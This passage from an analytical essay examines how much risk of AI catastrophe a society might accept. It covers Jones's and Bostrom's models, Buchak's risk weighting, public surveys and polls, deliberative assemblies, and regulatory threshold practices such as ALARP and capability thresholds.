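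The results are sensitive to the assumed risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so she never switches the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both risk figures. The 33% is the risk she runs by stopping at the best moment, not a break-even probability. If she could only have the 55-fold increase as a single gamble, she would accept a risk of up to 40%, because the increase would raise the value of a year of life from 6 to 10.

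The second version gives break-even probabilities directly. The planner adopts the AI permanently or not at all, and x is the one-off probability that it kills everyone immediately. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. If U is total welfare over all future years, with later years discounted, she adopts the AI when

(1 − x)·U(with AI) > U(without AI), that is, when x < 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

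| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones's later slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), don't quite match these figures. They give the acceptable risk with 10% growth as 33% for logarithmic utility and "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3. The second figure is right for γ = 3, but for γ = 2 the paper gives 4% in its first version and 4.9% in its second. Jones also used 4% when he explained the work to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. A threshold for γ = 2 taken from the slides would be less than half of what the model implies.

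### Why longer lives justify more risk than wealth

With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c. That is 6 today, 6.9 if people were ten times richer, and never more than 7. Unlimited wealth tomorrow would therefore justify a risk of at most 1 in 7, or 14%, even if the economy would otherwise never grow again. Ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain anyway, so the break-even risk falls to 7.1%. On the scale used in the deployment example, a future without AI is worth about 93 and one with unlimited wealth is worth 100.

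Logarithmic utility has no such ceiling, because each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Unlimited consumption would then have infinite utility and justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and points to a large economics literature that concentrates on γ above 1.

Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Halving mortality would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Even if the AI made nobody richer, a planner who didn't discount later years would accept a 50% risk of extinction for that gain, and one who used the table's discounting would accept 25%. This is why the figures for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are so close together once mortality halves.

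So this γ measures how quickly people run out of good uses for money, which was Alice's reason for refusing the coin flip, but not Bob's. The planner is risk-neutral about the number of years people live, so she regards the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject that equivalence and might want a lower threshold. Buchak's rule can add the missing caution. If we treat the two welfare totals as fixed amounts, r(p) = p² reduces the break-even risk for γ = 2 from 4.9% to 2.5%, and from 29% to 16% if mortality halves.

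### From 40 years to 1,400

Bostrom leaves money out of his simplest model and counts years of life. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, might keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

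(1 − x)·1,400 > 40, that is, when x < 97%.

The calculation is the same as in the deployment example, with 40 years in place of 90 and 1,400 in place of 100. The percentage is much higher because the system multiplies the years people have by 35, instead of increasing them by a ninth. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then adds a discount rate, a better quality of life and some risk aversion. The table shows how these change the limit when the only alternative is never to launch. Its first two columns follow from the formulas in his appendices. The last column, which is not Bostrom's, applies Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² to his assumptions, so its first entry is the solution of (1 − x)²·1,400 = 40.

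| If the launch succeeds, people get | Risk-neutral | γ = 0.26 | r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 93% | 83% |
| 60 years | 33% | 26% | 18% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 35% | 25% |
| The same, with each year twice as good | 72% | 61% | 47% |

Discounting has a much larger effect than either kind of caution. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts a twentieth as much as a year today. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 and the ordinary 40 about 18, so the gain shrinks from 1,360 years to about 15.

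All three columns treat average lifespans as guaranteed, although without AI a person might die next week or in 70 years. Someone with r(p) = p² would also dislike that uncertainty. If her risk of death is constant from year to year, as Bostrom assumes, including the uncertainty halves the value of both 40 years and 1,400 years, so the 83% doesn't change. With discounting, including it raises the 25% to 37%, because holding back no longer looks so safe.

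### Two different γs

Jones's γ and Bostrom's γ measure different things, so Bostrom's value of 0.26 is not necessarily bolder than Jones's 2 or 3. Jones's γ applies to a person's yearly consumption, while Bostrom's applies to the total discounted, quality-adjusted life a person gets. One person could easily have both values, gaining little from a larger house but a great deal from another century of life. Exchanging the values would make both models give extreme answers. If γ were 2 over years of life, no benefit could justify any risk of immediate death. Unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction if γ were 0.26 over consumption.

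The γ of 0.26 comes from health economists' estimates of how people value length of life, and it may be too low for this purpose. Without discounting, it implies that a person would accept a 40% chance of dying today to double her remaining years. Bostrom remarks that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and immediate death, and many would presumably refuse at 40% too. But a much higher γ still gives a large threshold. By the same formula, someone who would accept only a 10% risk of death to double her remaining life would accept a 42% risk for 1,400 years.

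### The option of waiting

So far the alternative to deployment has been never to deploy, which makes the system look better than it should. If safety research is reducing the risk, the planner can also deploy later. In Bostrom's model, delay costs lives because people go on dying at the ordinary rate, but it also makes the eventual launch safer. Without discounting, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

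x = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s),

where m₀ is the annual death rate without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate with it (1/1,400), and s is the rate at which the risk is falling.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Highest risk at which launching now beats waiting |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1% | 69% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best plan is to wait about nine years and launch when the risk is 19%. Bostrom emphasises that most of these delays are short. Under the same formula, his 97% threshold applies only if waiting does not reduce the risk, and modest safety progress lowers the threshold more than any of the risk attitudes in the previous table.

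Taken literally, this formula allows a developer to launch at a higher risk if its safety work has stalled. A regulator applying it should therefore use the progress the developer could make with a serious effort, not the progress it is making.

Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress just after a superintelligent system exists but before anyone deploys it widely, since researchers could then test the system itself. He therefore advises developing the capability quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In another model, the developer doesn't know the risk and learns about it from tests that each fail with a probability equal to the current risk. Tests like these can identify a very risky system, but they can't reliably distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%. A regulator with no better tests couldn't enforce a threshold in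 that range, however well justified it was.

Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can't go any lower. Houlden's model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) includes both that option and economic growth without AI. If the economy grows by 2% a year while the AI is off, a planner with almost logarithmic utility runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. The total risk she takes drops from about 31% to 14%, because extinction would also deprive people of the growth they could have had without AI.

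Houlden next considers a six-month pause that cuts the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming the AI would produce 30% growth. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the planner discounts the future lightly or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. For longer pauses, Houlden first found that the best length was zero in many cases. In August 2025 he reported that the code had mistakenly returned a local optimum instead of the best overall answer. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that were missing from the original table, so the original result isn't good evidence against pausing.

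A planner can also pay to make AI safer. In the paper behind the 2025 slides, Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway with a 1% risk of extinction, and that spending could remove up to half of that risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Under his baseline assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which by his formula reduces the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. When he varied the assumptions at random, the best amount averaged about 8% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs, typically because the risk was small or the spending ineffective.

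A risk of 1% is well below the 4.9% limit in the earlier model for γ = 2, the value Jones also uses here. A developer could therefore pass the threshold comfortably and still neglect precautions worth a large part of national income. Meeting a break-even probability is not enough to justify deployment, because that probability comes from comparing the system as it is only with no system at all.

### Who counts

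Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now, so extinction is no worse in his model than the deaths of the present population. Even a little concern for future generations changes the answer. In the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely would wait about ten years longer and launch at a risk of roughly 6% instead of 19%.

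In Jones's model with one-off risk, the planner counts future people, though she discounts their welfare. A commenter in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, an online discussion of the model, nonetheless objects that it also ignores the vast future that extinction would destroy, and so overvalues risky options. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the break-even risk for unlimited consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if the AI also halves mortality, lowering the discount rate raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too and the population would grow faster. Giving more weight to the future can therefore raise the acceptable risk, although the 91% threshold depends heavily on the assumption that longer lives will keep adding people indefinitely.

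Critics of Bostrom's 97% cite his own footnote, which says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, it would be equally acceptable under the model to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. The critics add that if future generations matter at all, gambling with everyone's lives is even worse than killing 97% for certain, because the surviving 3% could rebuild.

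He replies that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, but that this does not make such risks acceptable. Because the simplest model ignores fairness and diminishing returns, he goes on to more complicated ones. He adds that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that the certain deaths would produce extremely unequal outcomes. The reply is fair, and he says in the paper that the analysis alone supports no particular policy. But his later models still count only the welfare of existing people, so they are no better at showing what risks anyone may impose on others.

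His surgery analogy raises the same issue. Bostrom prefers it to Russian roulette because the patient will die without treatment, and it usefully corrects the idea that the world without AI is safe. But a surgical patient normally consents and risks only her own life. Critics point out that people also want their children to live and humanity to continue, and that a calculation in years of life leaves out those wishes. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, and suggests that its effects may roughly cancel out, since people with elderly parents have a reason to hurry and people with young children have a reason to wait. This answers the objection about families but doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue.

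The analogy also leaves out other treatments. Bostrom acknowledges that better medicine could reduce mortality before superintelligence is deployed, and finds that this would make longer delays worthwhile, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is in his main models. Some critics think that medical research, perhaps aided by narrower AI systems, could extend lives considerably within a few decades. If so, 40 years is too low a figure for remaining life without superintelligence.

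### One planner for people with different stakes

Modeling society as a single planner with a single γ also hides large disagreements. Jones notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on AI, because they would gain more from growth. In his first model, even if everyone has γ = 2, someone with half of average US consumption would want to run the AI for about 11 years at a total risk of 11%, while someone with twice the average wouldn't want to switch it on.

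Age has a similar effect in Bostrom's model. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, a person with five years to live would launch at a 65% risk, while one with 60 years left would wait until the risk was down to 13%. Both are neutral towards risk and differ only in how much they have to lose, but a regulator who saw these two thresholds in a survey might conclude that older people are more willing to take risks.

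Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off would mean launching advanced AI sooner, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. Buchak's rule also favours the worse off, but it is cautious about a shared catastrophe. A regulator who follows it would face a conflict between launching early for a dying patient and protecting everyone from extinction.

Bostrom considers the view that a person has had a full life by about 70 and gains little from living longer. On this view, the young have the strongest claim to protection and the best time to launch is much later. He rejects it because people's low opinion of extreme old age probably reflects illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange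 for excellent health.

### What would narrow the range

Both authors assume that if AI doesn't kill everyone, it delivers the benefits. This assumption is generous, and it determines how much the attitude to risk matters. Suppose instead that a launch that avoids catastrophe has only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves them with the usual 40. A risk-neutral person would still accept a 77% risk of extinction, but someone with r(p) = p² would accept only 14%, and someone at Buchak's limit of reasonable caution only 3%. If avoiding catastrophe guaranteed the 1,400 years, the same three people would accept 97%, 83% and 75%.

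Critics also complain that Bostrom treats death as the worst outcome, although a powerful AI system, or whoever controlled it, could keep people alive in misery. If half of all catastrophes gave people 1,400 years as bad as the good years would be good, the limit would fall from 97% to 65% for a risk-neutral person and from 83% to 39% for someone with r(p) = p². But Bostrom points out that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a higher probability of misalignment tolerable.

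We need an estimate of the risk itself to see what information would change a decision. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Under his one-off model with γ = 2, either risk is too high for AI that only produces 10% growth but acceptable for AI that also halves mortality. Replacing risk neutrality with Buchak's limit of reasonable caution changes neither decision, since it lowers the threshold for AI that also halves mortality from 29% to about 12%, which is still above both estimates. But in Bostrom's model, the doubtful figure of 1,400 years would lead a risk-neutral person and a very cautious one to different decisions at either estimate.

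A regulator who could learn only one thing should therefore ask how much the system would improve people's health and how likely it is to do so. Next she should find out how quickly further work would reduce the risk. Better knowledge of the public's risk attitudes would narrow the range much less if the benefits were large and nearly certain, but it would matter a great deal if they were small or speculative, as is probably the case for most of the individual AI models that a regulator will have to approve or reject.

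## What people say they would accept

The most direct evidence about how much AI risk people would accept comes from Australia. In 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland put several trade-offs to 933 Australians. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports these answers:

- 94% expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
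- 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

Noetel paraphrases the questions, and the exact wording could greatly affect the answers. "Catastrophe" might mean that everyone dies or that a tenth of humanity does, and the same person could reasonably set very different limits for each.

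The 94% figure is the most striking but probably the least useful. As Noetel describes it, the question doesn't mention any downside to more safety, so respondents had no reason to ask for less. If half the sample refused the 1% risk, at least 44 people in every 100 expected aviation-level safety but did not refuse a much higher risk. Some of them may have been unsure, or willing to relax the standard for a large enough benefit. A regulator can't use the answer as a threshold.

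The ten-year delay involves a trade that is easy to accept. A risk-neutral person would support it if waiting reduced the value of a future with AI by less than about 4.5%, and someone with r(p) = p² would accept a reduction of up to 9%. So 80% support is only weak evidence of caution. Many respondents would not live to see the end of a 50-year delay, so those who support it probably expect little from advanced AI for themselves, or care about people who will be alive later.

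### A flight and a century

Noetel compares the public's expectations with the estimated 1-in-30-million risk of dying on a commercial flight and with expert forecasts that put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. Noetel concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than aviation.

The 1 in 30 million figure is one passenger's risk on one trip, while the 2% figure is the whole world's risk over about 75 years. Dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million gives 600,000, not 4,000. The 4,000 seems to come from comparing deaths per year. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000 deaths a year, which fits Noetel's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day. But a 2% chance of killing all 8 billion people, spread over 75 years, averages more than 2 million deaths a year, or about 14,000 times aviation's toll. The multiple of 4,000 makes sense only if a typical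 AI catastrophe would leave most people alive.

A fairer comparison uses one person's risks over the same period. Someone who took four flights a year until 2100 would run a total risk from flying of about 1 in 100,000. A 2% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would be 2,000 times that risk, or 22 times the risk for someone who flew every day. Noetel is therefore right that the forecasters' estimates far exceed the risk of flying, but the size of the gap depends on how often a person flies.

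The unit also determines how strict an aviation standard for AI would be. If a billion people each used an AI system once a day, and each use carried the same risk as a flight, about 12,000 people would die each year. That is 80 times aviation's current toll, so a per-use standard is presumably not what the 94% wanted.

### Why someone might refuse a 1% risk

The third question comes closest to asking for a break-even probability. Suppose, as in Bostrom's model, that a person has 40 years left. Even if we ignore the climate, the offer raises this to 60. For those 20 extra years, a risk-neutral person would accept up to a 33% risk of immediate death, and someone at Buchak's limit of reasonable caution would accept up to 14.5%.

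To refuse at 1% purely out of caution, a person would have to give a 99% chance of a benefit less than two-thirds of the weight they give a certain benefit. With a risk function of the form p^k, that requires a k of about 40, which gives the worse half of the possibilities a trillion times the weight of the better half. Someone who cared intensely about certainty itself might also refuse, but it is hard to believe that half of Australians are like this. Most of the refusals are probably due at least partly to other reasons.

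The table shows how strong each of four other reasons would have to be to make someone refuse, first for a risk-neutral person and then for a person who is already as cautious as Buchak thinks reasonable.

| Reason for refusing at 1% | Risk-neutral person | Person at Buchak's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the benefits | Gives the extra years less than a 2% chance of arriving | Less than a 32% chance |
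| Satisfaction with life as it is | Values the whole offer at less than 5 more months of her present life | Less than 13 months |
| Distrust of developers | Thinks the true risk is above 33% | Above 14.5% |
| Concern for humanity's future | Thinks the catastrophe is at least 50 times as bad as losing her own 40 years | At least 19 times as bad |

Caution and doubt together explain a refusal much more easily than either does alone. A cautious person who thinks AI companies have a 30% chance of delivering the extra years, which is not an extreme belief, should turn the offer down. Concern for humanity's future could also be enough by itself, but only if it is for something that the catastrophe alone affects, such as the existence of later generations. Concern for other people alive today would not be enough, because they would share the benefits as well as the risk.

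Other surveys suggest that many people doubt AI's benefits and distrust technology companies. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 65% of 3,543 respondents held this view. People who expect AI to do more harm than good even without a catastrophe would refuse any added risk. Only 23% of the Queensland sample trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe. According to Melbourne Business School, 83% of Australians would be more willing to trust AI systems with assurances such as monitoring and adherence to international standards.

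A regulator should respond differently to each reason. If people refuse because they doubt the benefits, evidence of them could change their minds. If they distrust developers, independent audits might help. But if they understand and believe the offer and still prefer their current lives, they want a low threshold, and the regulator has no mistake to correct.

### Questions that would separate the reasons

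Researchers could find out how much each reason contributes by asking the same person several versions of the question and changing one feature at a time:

1. How likely is it that AI will bring these benefits, and how likely is it to cause a catastrophe?
2. If you could have the benefits for certain, how many extra years of your present life would be equally good?
3. What risk of death would you accept for the same benefits from a medical treatment with a long record and well-known odds?
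4. What if everyone received the treatment, and it would either work for everyone or kill everyone?
5. What if the benefits and the shared risk came from a company's AI system?
6. How would your answer change if experts disagreed about the odds, if the world already faced a 3% risk of the same catastrophe, or if the catastrophe would destroy only half of what people have?

Suppose a woman with 40 years left says the benefits are as good as 10 more years of her present life. A risk-neutral person with the same values would accept up to a 20% risk for the treatment. If she accepts only 10%, her k is about 2.1. If her limit falls to 4% when everyone shares the risk and to 1% when the risk comes from an AI company, then most of her reluctance about AI does not come from her ordinary attitude to risk. Her answer to the fifth question alone would imply a k of about 22.

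The second question involves no gamble, so unlike the standard gamble, it doesn't mix her caution with how much she values the benefits. The last part of the sixth question helps to distinguish diminishing returns from caution about probabilities.

Some surveys already distinguish worry about harm from worry about the unknown. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people to rate on seven-point scales whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its consequences are, and whether it needs regulation. However, a score of 5 out of 7 can't be converted into a probability. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) criticizes most studies for asking only how risky people find AI, and not what they think the risk is.

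Trust can also matter independently of worry. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their views on AI risk. Groups that worried more about AI considered various driving hazards more serious. However, their comparisons of AI and human drivers varied with trust rather than worry.

### How the public and experts weigh risks and benefits

AI experts may simply be bolder than the public, and *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) provides some evidence for this. The study asked 1,100 people in Germany and 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands, about 71 possible developments, from better health care to AI that regards humans as a threat. Each participant rated 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value.

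Brauner and colleagues then estimated how strongly people's ratings of risk and benefit predicted their overall judgement of AI. Benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public (0.70 against 0.36) and about three times as much for experts (0.62 against 0.20).

These weights are not risk attitudes in Buchak's sense. A person's "risk" rating mixes how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and the weights don't show what chance of disaster anyone would accept. People who see more risk also tend to see less benefit, especially among the public.

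The public likes AI less than the experts do, and the explanation is that it sees more risk and less benefit, not that it weighs them differently. On a scale from −100% to +100%, the public's average overall judgement was −20% and the experts' was −4%. The public's average for perceived risk was 35%, against the experts' 19%, and for perceived benefit it was −5%, against 15%. If we put the experts' average perceptions into the equation for the public, the predicted judgement rises to about 0, which is at least as favourable as the experts' own. If we put the public's perceptions into the experts' equation, the predicted judgement falls to −20%.

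Disagreement among experts also seems to come from different beliefs about the facts, not just different views on how much risk to take. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from effectively zero to 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe, though this doesn't show which side is right.

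*AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) compared attitudes to traffic surveillance in China, Europe and the United States. Acceptance and perceived risk of conventional surveillance were about the same in all three places. Chinese participants were more accepting of AI surveillance, but they also thought it more capable and less risky, so the gap may reflect different expectations of AI rather than a greater willingness to take risks. Greater exposure to AI doesn't necessarily reassure people. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, Gault (2026) reports that Gallup found more fear for the future in wealthy countries with many daily AI users.

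### Polls on the pace of AI

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a September survey of 2,140 adults, 64% said so and 8% said it was moving too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In February, 63% said it was moving too fast, 2% said too slowly and 16% were unsure (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought it was moving too fast.

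Although this is strong evidence of what people want, it reveals little about their attitudes to risk. In the version of Bostrom's model where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, a risk-neutral person would wait about nine years before launching. Such a person could tell a pollster that AI was moving too fast without being risk-averse.

The answers may also reflect politics. The September survey found a 22-point gap between Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%), while YouGov's poll at the end of May found a gap of only 5 points (71% and 66%). The polls used different methods, but stable attitudes to risk would be unlikely to produce such different gaps within four months.

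The wording of a survey can change the percentages even when negative views still outnumber positive ones. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys and finds more negative views than positive ones in all of them. But when a survey offers a middle answer, many people take it, as 37% did in a recent Pew survey. This may also explain the gap between two Australian polls this year. In the Lowy Institute's poll, 64% said that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits and only 2% chose neither side, while in Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), 46% said that the risks outweigh the benefits.

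A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. The question at least included a reason to want speed, but it left out how much safer a slower pace would be and how far ahead China might get.

### Choosing for oneself and for others

Researchers can ask people in a survey what risk they would take themselves or what risk they would allow for everyone. If people were much more cautious on behalf of others, a regulator would get different thresholds from the two questions.

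On average, people don't seem to be more cautious or bolder when choosing for others than when choosing for themselves. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference. Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), another meta-analysis, began from similarly conflicting evidence, with some studies showing bolder choices for others and some more cautious ones. The average difference across studies of this kind is very small at most.

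An average difference near zero between the risks people accept for themselves and for others can hide differences that cancel out. Batteux and colleagues found that the type of decision mattered, and so did whether it was framed as a gain or a loss. In the usual experiments, the person choosing for others doesn't share their risk, whereas someone who votes to release a dangerous AI system is exposed to it along with everyone else. Researchers should therefore ask about both personal and shared risks, but a regulator who has only personal answers needn't assume that people would want much more caution for their neighbours.

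These findings also don't show how cautious a regulator ought to be. Buchak could accept that people choose for strangers much as they choose for themselves, and still argue that they should be more careful when choosing for strangers.

### Can people judge small probabilities?

People may not have stable views about a 1% risk of catastrophe, in which case their answers may depend more on the format of the question than on the size of the risk. Nobody has experience with such a choice, and many people find it hard to feel any difference between 1% and 0.1%.

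Survey tools can distort people's answers about small risks. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a decade or two, using a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of 1%. A person who believed the probability was 0.2% had to choose either 0% or 1%, which is five times her estimate. This is a serious limitation when the thresholds under discussion are often between 0.1% and 5%.

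Who is surveyed can matter even more. Before a public event at Harvard about AI risk, the median attendee put the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 40–60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey answered 5% to a similar question. People who attend such an event are not typical, but part of the gap may also come from slightly different wording and from the answer format, since attendees chose from ranges while researchers typed in a number.

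Researchers could test whether people's answers depend on the size of the risk by offering the Queensland trade to three random groups, one at a risk of 0.1%, one at 1% and one at 10%. If half of each group refused, the answers would reflect a general reluctance to gamble with AI, and nobody should treat 1% as the public's limit. If refusals rose steadily with the risk, the answers would deserve more trust. The researchers should also repeat the questions a few weeks later and show the odds in more than one way, such as "1 in 1,000" alongside "0.1%".

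Unstable answers would still be somewhat useful. People who can't say whether their limit is 0.5% or 2% may consistently prefer a delay to a launch, or an audited developer to an unaudited one. A regulator could act on those preferences without knowing the exact limit.

### Assemblies

If people have no settled attitude to AI risk, a survey may partly create the answers it records. Organisers of deliberative assemblies accept that their process will also shape people's answers, and they try to make those answers well considered. They choose a group of ordinary people, usually at random, give them time and balanced evidence, and let them question experts and argue with one another before they decide.

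An early attempt to involve the public in decisions about AI fell well short of this. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) showed 1,000 Americans pairs of statements about what AI safety requires and asked which they preferred in each pair. Participants could add their own statements, and they wrote all five of the most popular ones. The top statement was about people understanding AI systems and not relying too heavily on them. The least popular of the 136 statements called for getting rid of regulations. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results, and six participants discussed them with the company.

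The exercise shows that the public can contribute ideas that organisers miss. But most participants voted alone, and they ranked priorities rather than acceptable probabilities. The organisers also removed statements they considered impossible to act on, including one that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. That rule is reasonable for deciding which tests to run on a model, but in an assembly on risk thresholds it would exclude the people whose threshold is zero.

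A better assembly for this purpose would ask its members the six questions above privately, at the start and again at the end. If their limits changed, the organisers could see whether the members had changed their estimates of the risk, their hopes for the benefits or their willingness to gamble. Running two assemblies with different experts and facilitators would show how much the result depended on the organisers. It would also reduce the sampling error, since the share of a random group of 100 who hold a view can differ from the share of the population by about 10 percentage points either way.

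Even after a well-run assembly, a regulator would have to decide whether to defer to its members or to the wider public. Suppose half of the public would refuse a 1% risk, but after four weekends of discussion most members of an assembly would accept 3%. The members have thought harder about the risk, which is a good reason to listen to them. But everyone else would bear it without having had those discussions, and many of them would still refuse it. If the members changed their minds because they learned the benefits were more likely than they had thought, the regulator can give the public the same evidence and ask again. She has much less to offer the public as a justification if the members became more willing to gamble.

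## How developers and regulators set thresholds now

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators of older industries usually set thresholds by looking at the risks people already run in activities such as driving, copying the limits of other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. These regulators seldom begin with surveys or assemblies. Most seem to have copied other industries' limits, which may be why so many cap an individual's risk of death at one in a million per year.

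### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

The US aviation limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. At that rate, a passenger with 40 years left to live loses a little over one second of expected life for each hour in the air. A passenger at Buchak's limit of reasonable caution would treat this like a loss of about three seconds. Almost anyone who chooses to fly gains far more than that, so even very cautious passengers would accept a higher risk rather than stay at home. We can therefore infer little about attitudes to risk from the limit. It is presumably so low because engineers can meet it at a price that passengers will pay.

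The British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death from a plant as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. The upper limit amounts to losing a day and a half of expected life per year, and the lower limit to losing 21 minutes. If the risk falls between these limits, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a rule that goes back to a 1974 law on safety at work. This means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

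ALARP builds in caution. If a life is worth $10 million, a precaution that removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of one death is worth $10,000 to a risk-neutral regulator. If she considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit, the operator must pay up to $30,000. For small risks, tripling the weight of the harm has the same effect as r(p) = p³, which is slightly more cautious than Buchak's limit. A factor of ten would go far beyond it. As Koessler and colleagues note, critics find the rule vague and say it stifles innovation. But it improves on a simple threshold because the operator can't stop as soon as the risk falls below the upper limit. In Jones's calculations, a developer could pass a break-even test while neglecting precautions worth a large part of national income, but ALARP would require the developer to take them.

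Limits on large accidents vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British authorities set the limit at a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities set it at 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. Attitudes to risk can't explain much of this 100,000-fold gap, since moving from risk neutrality to Buchak's limit changes a small threshold by a factor of only 2.6. Scope may explain more, because a limit for a whole transport network has to be looser than a limit for one tunnel. Anyone who borrows a number from another industry, including the aviation-level safety most Australians expect of AI, has to check what it covers.

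### Capability thresholds

Nobody can yet estimate an AI system's risk of catastrophe well enough to compare it with one in a million. Developers therefore mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability in a model that trigger safeguards or a halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or chemical weapons with catastrophic potential.

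Testers can measure a model's capabilities more easily than they can estimate the harm it will cause. But the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a mass-casualty biological attack, and experts expect one serious attempt every ten years. The model may raise an attempt's chance of success by at most 1 percentage point. If safeguards would keep nine in ten attackers from getting the model's help, the limit rises to 10 percentage points for those who do get it. Testers can then look for the abilities that would give attackers that much help. A more cautious regulator who halved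 the permitted risk would have to halve the permitted help, so a capability threshold reflects an attitude to risk even if nobody has stated one.

With this method, a developer states risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, so it can see whether it is stricter about one than the other. Fixing the acceptable risk in advance also makes it harder to rationalize a finished model's risk as acceptable. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and ignored how likely the harm was, which can make a threshold too strict or too lax.

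Koessler and colleagues concede that risk is hard to estimate reliably. There is little data on past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. A developer that must stay below a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that no one can easily aim for a particular total. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve.

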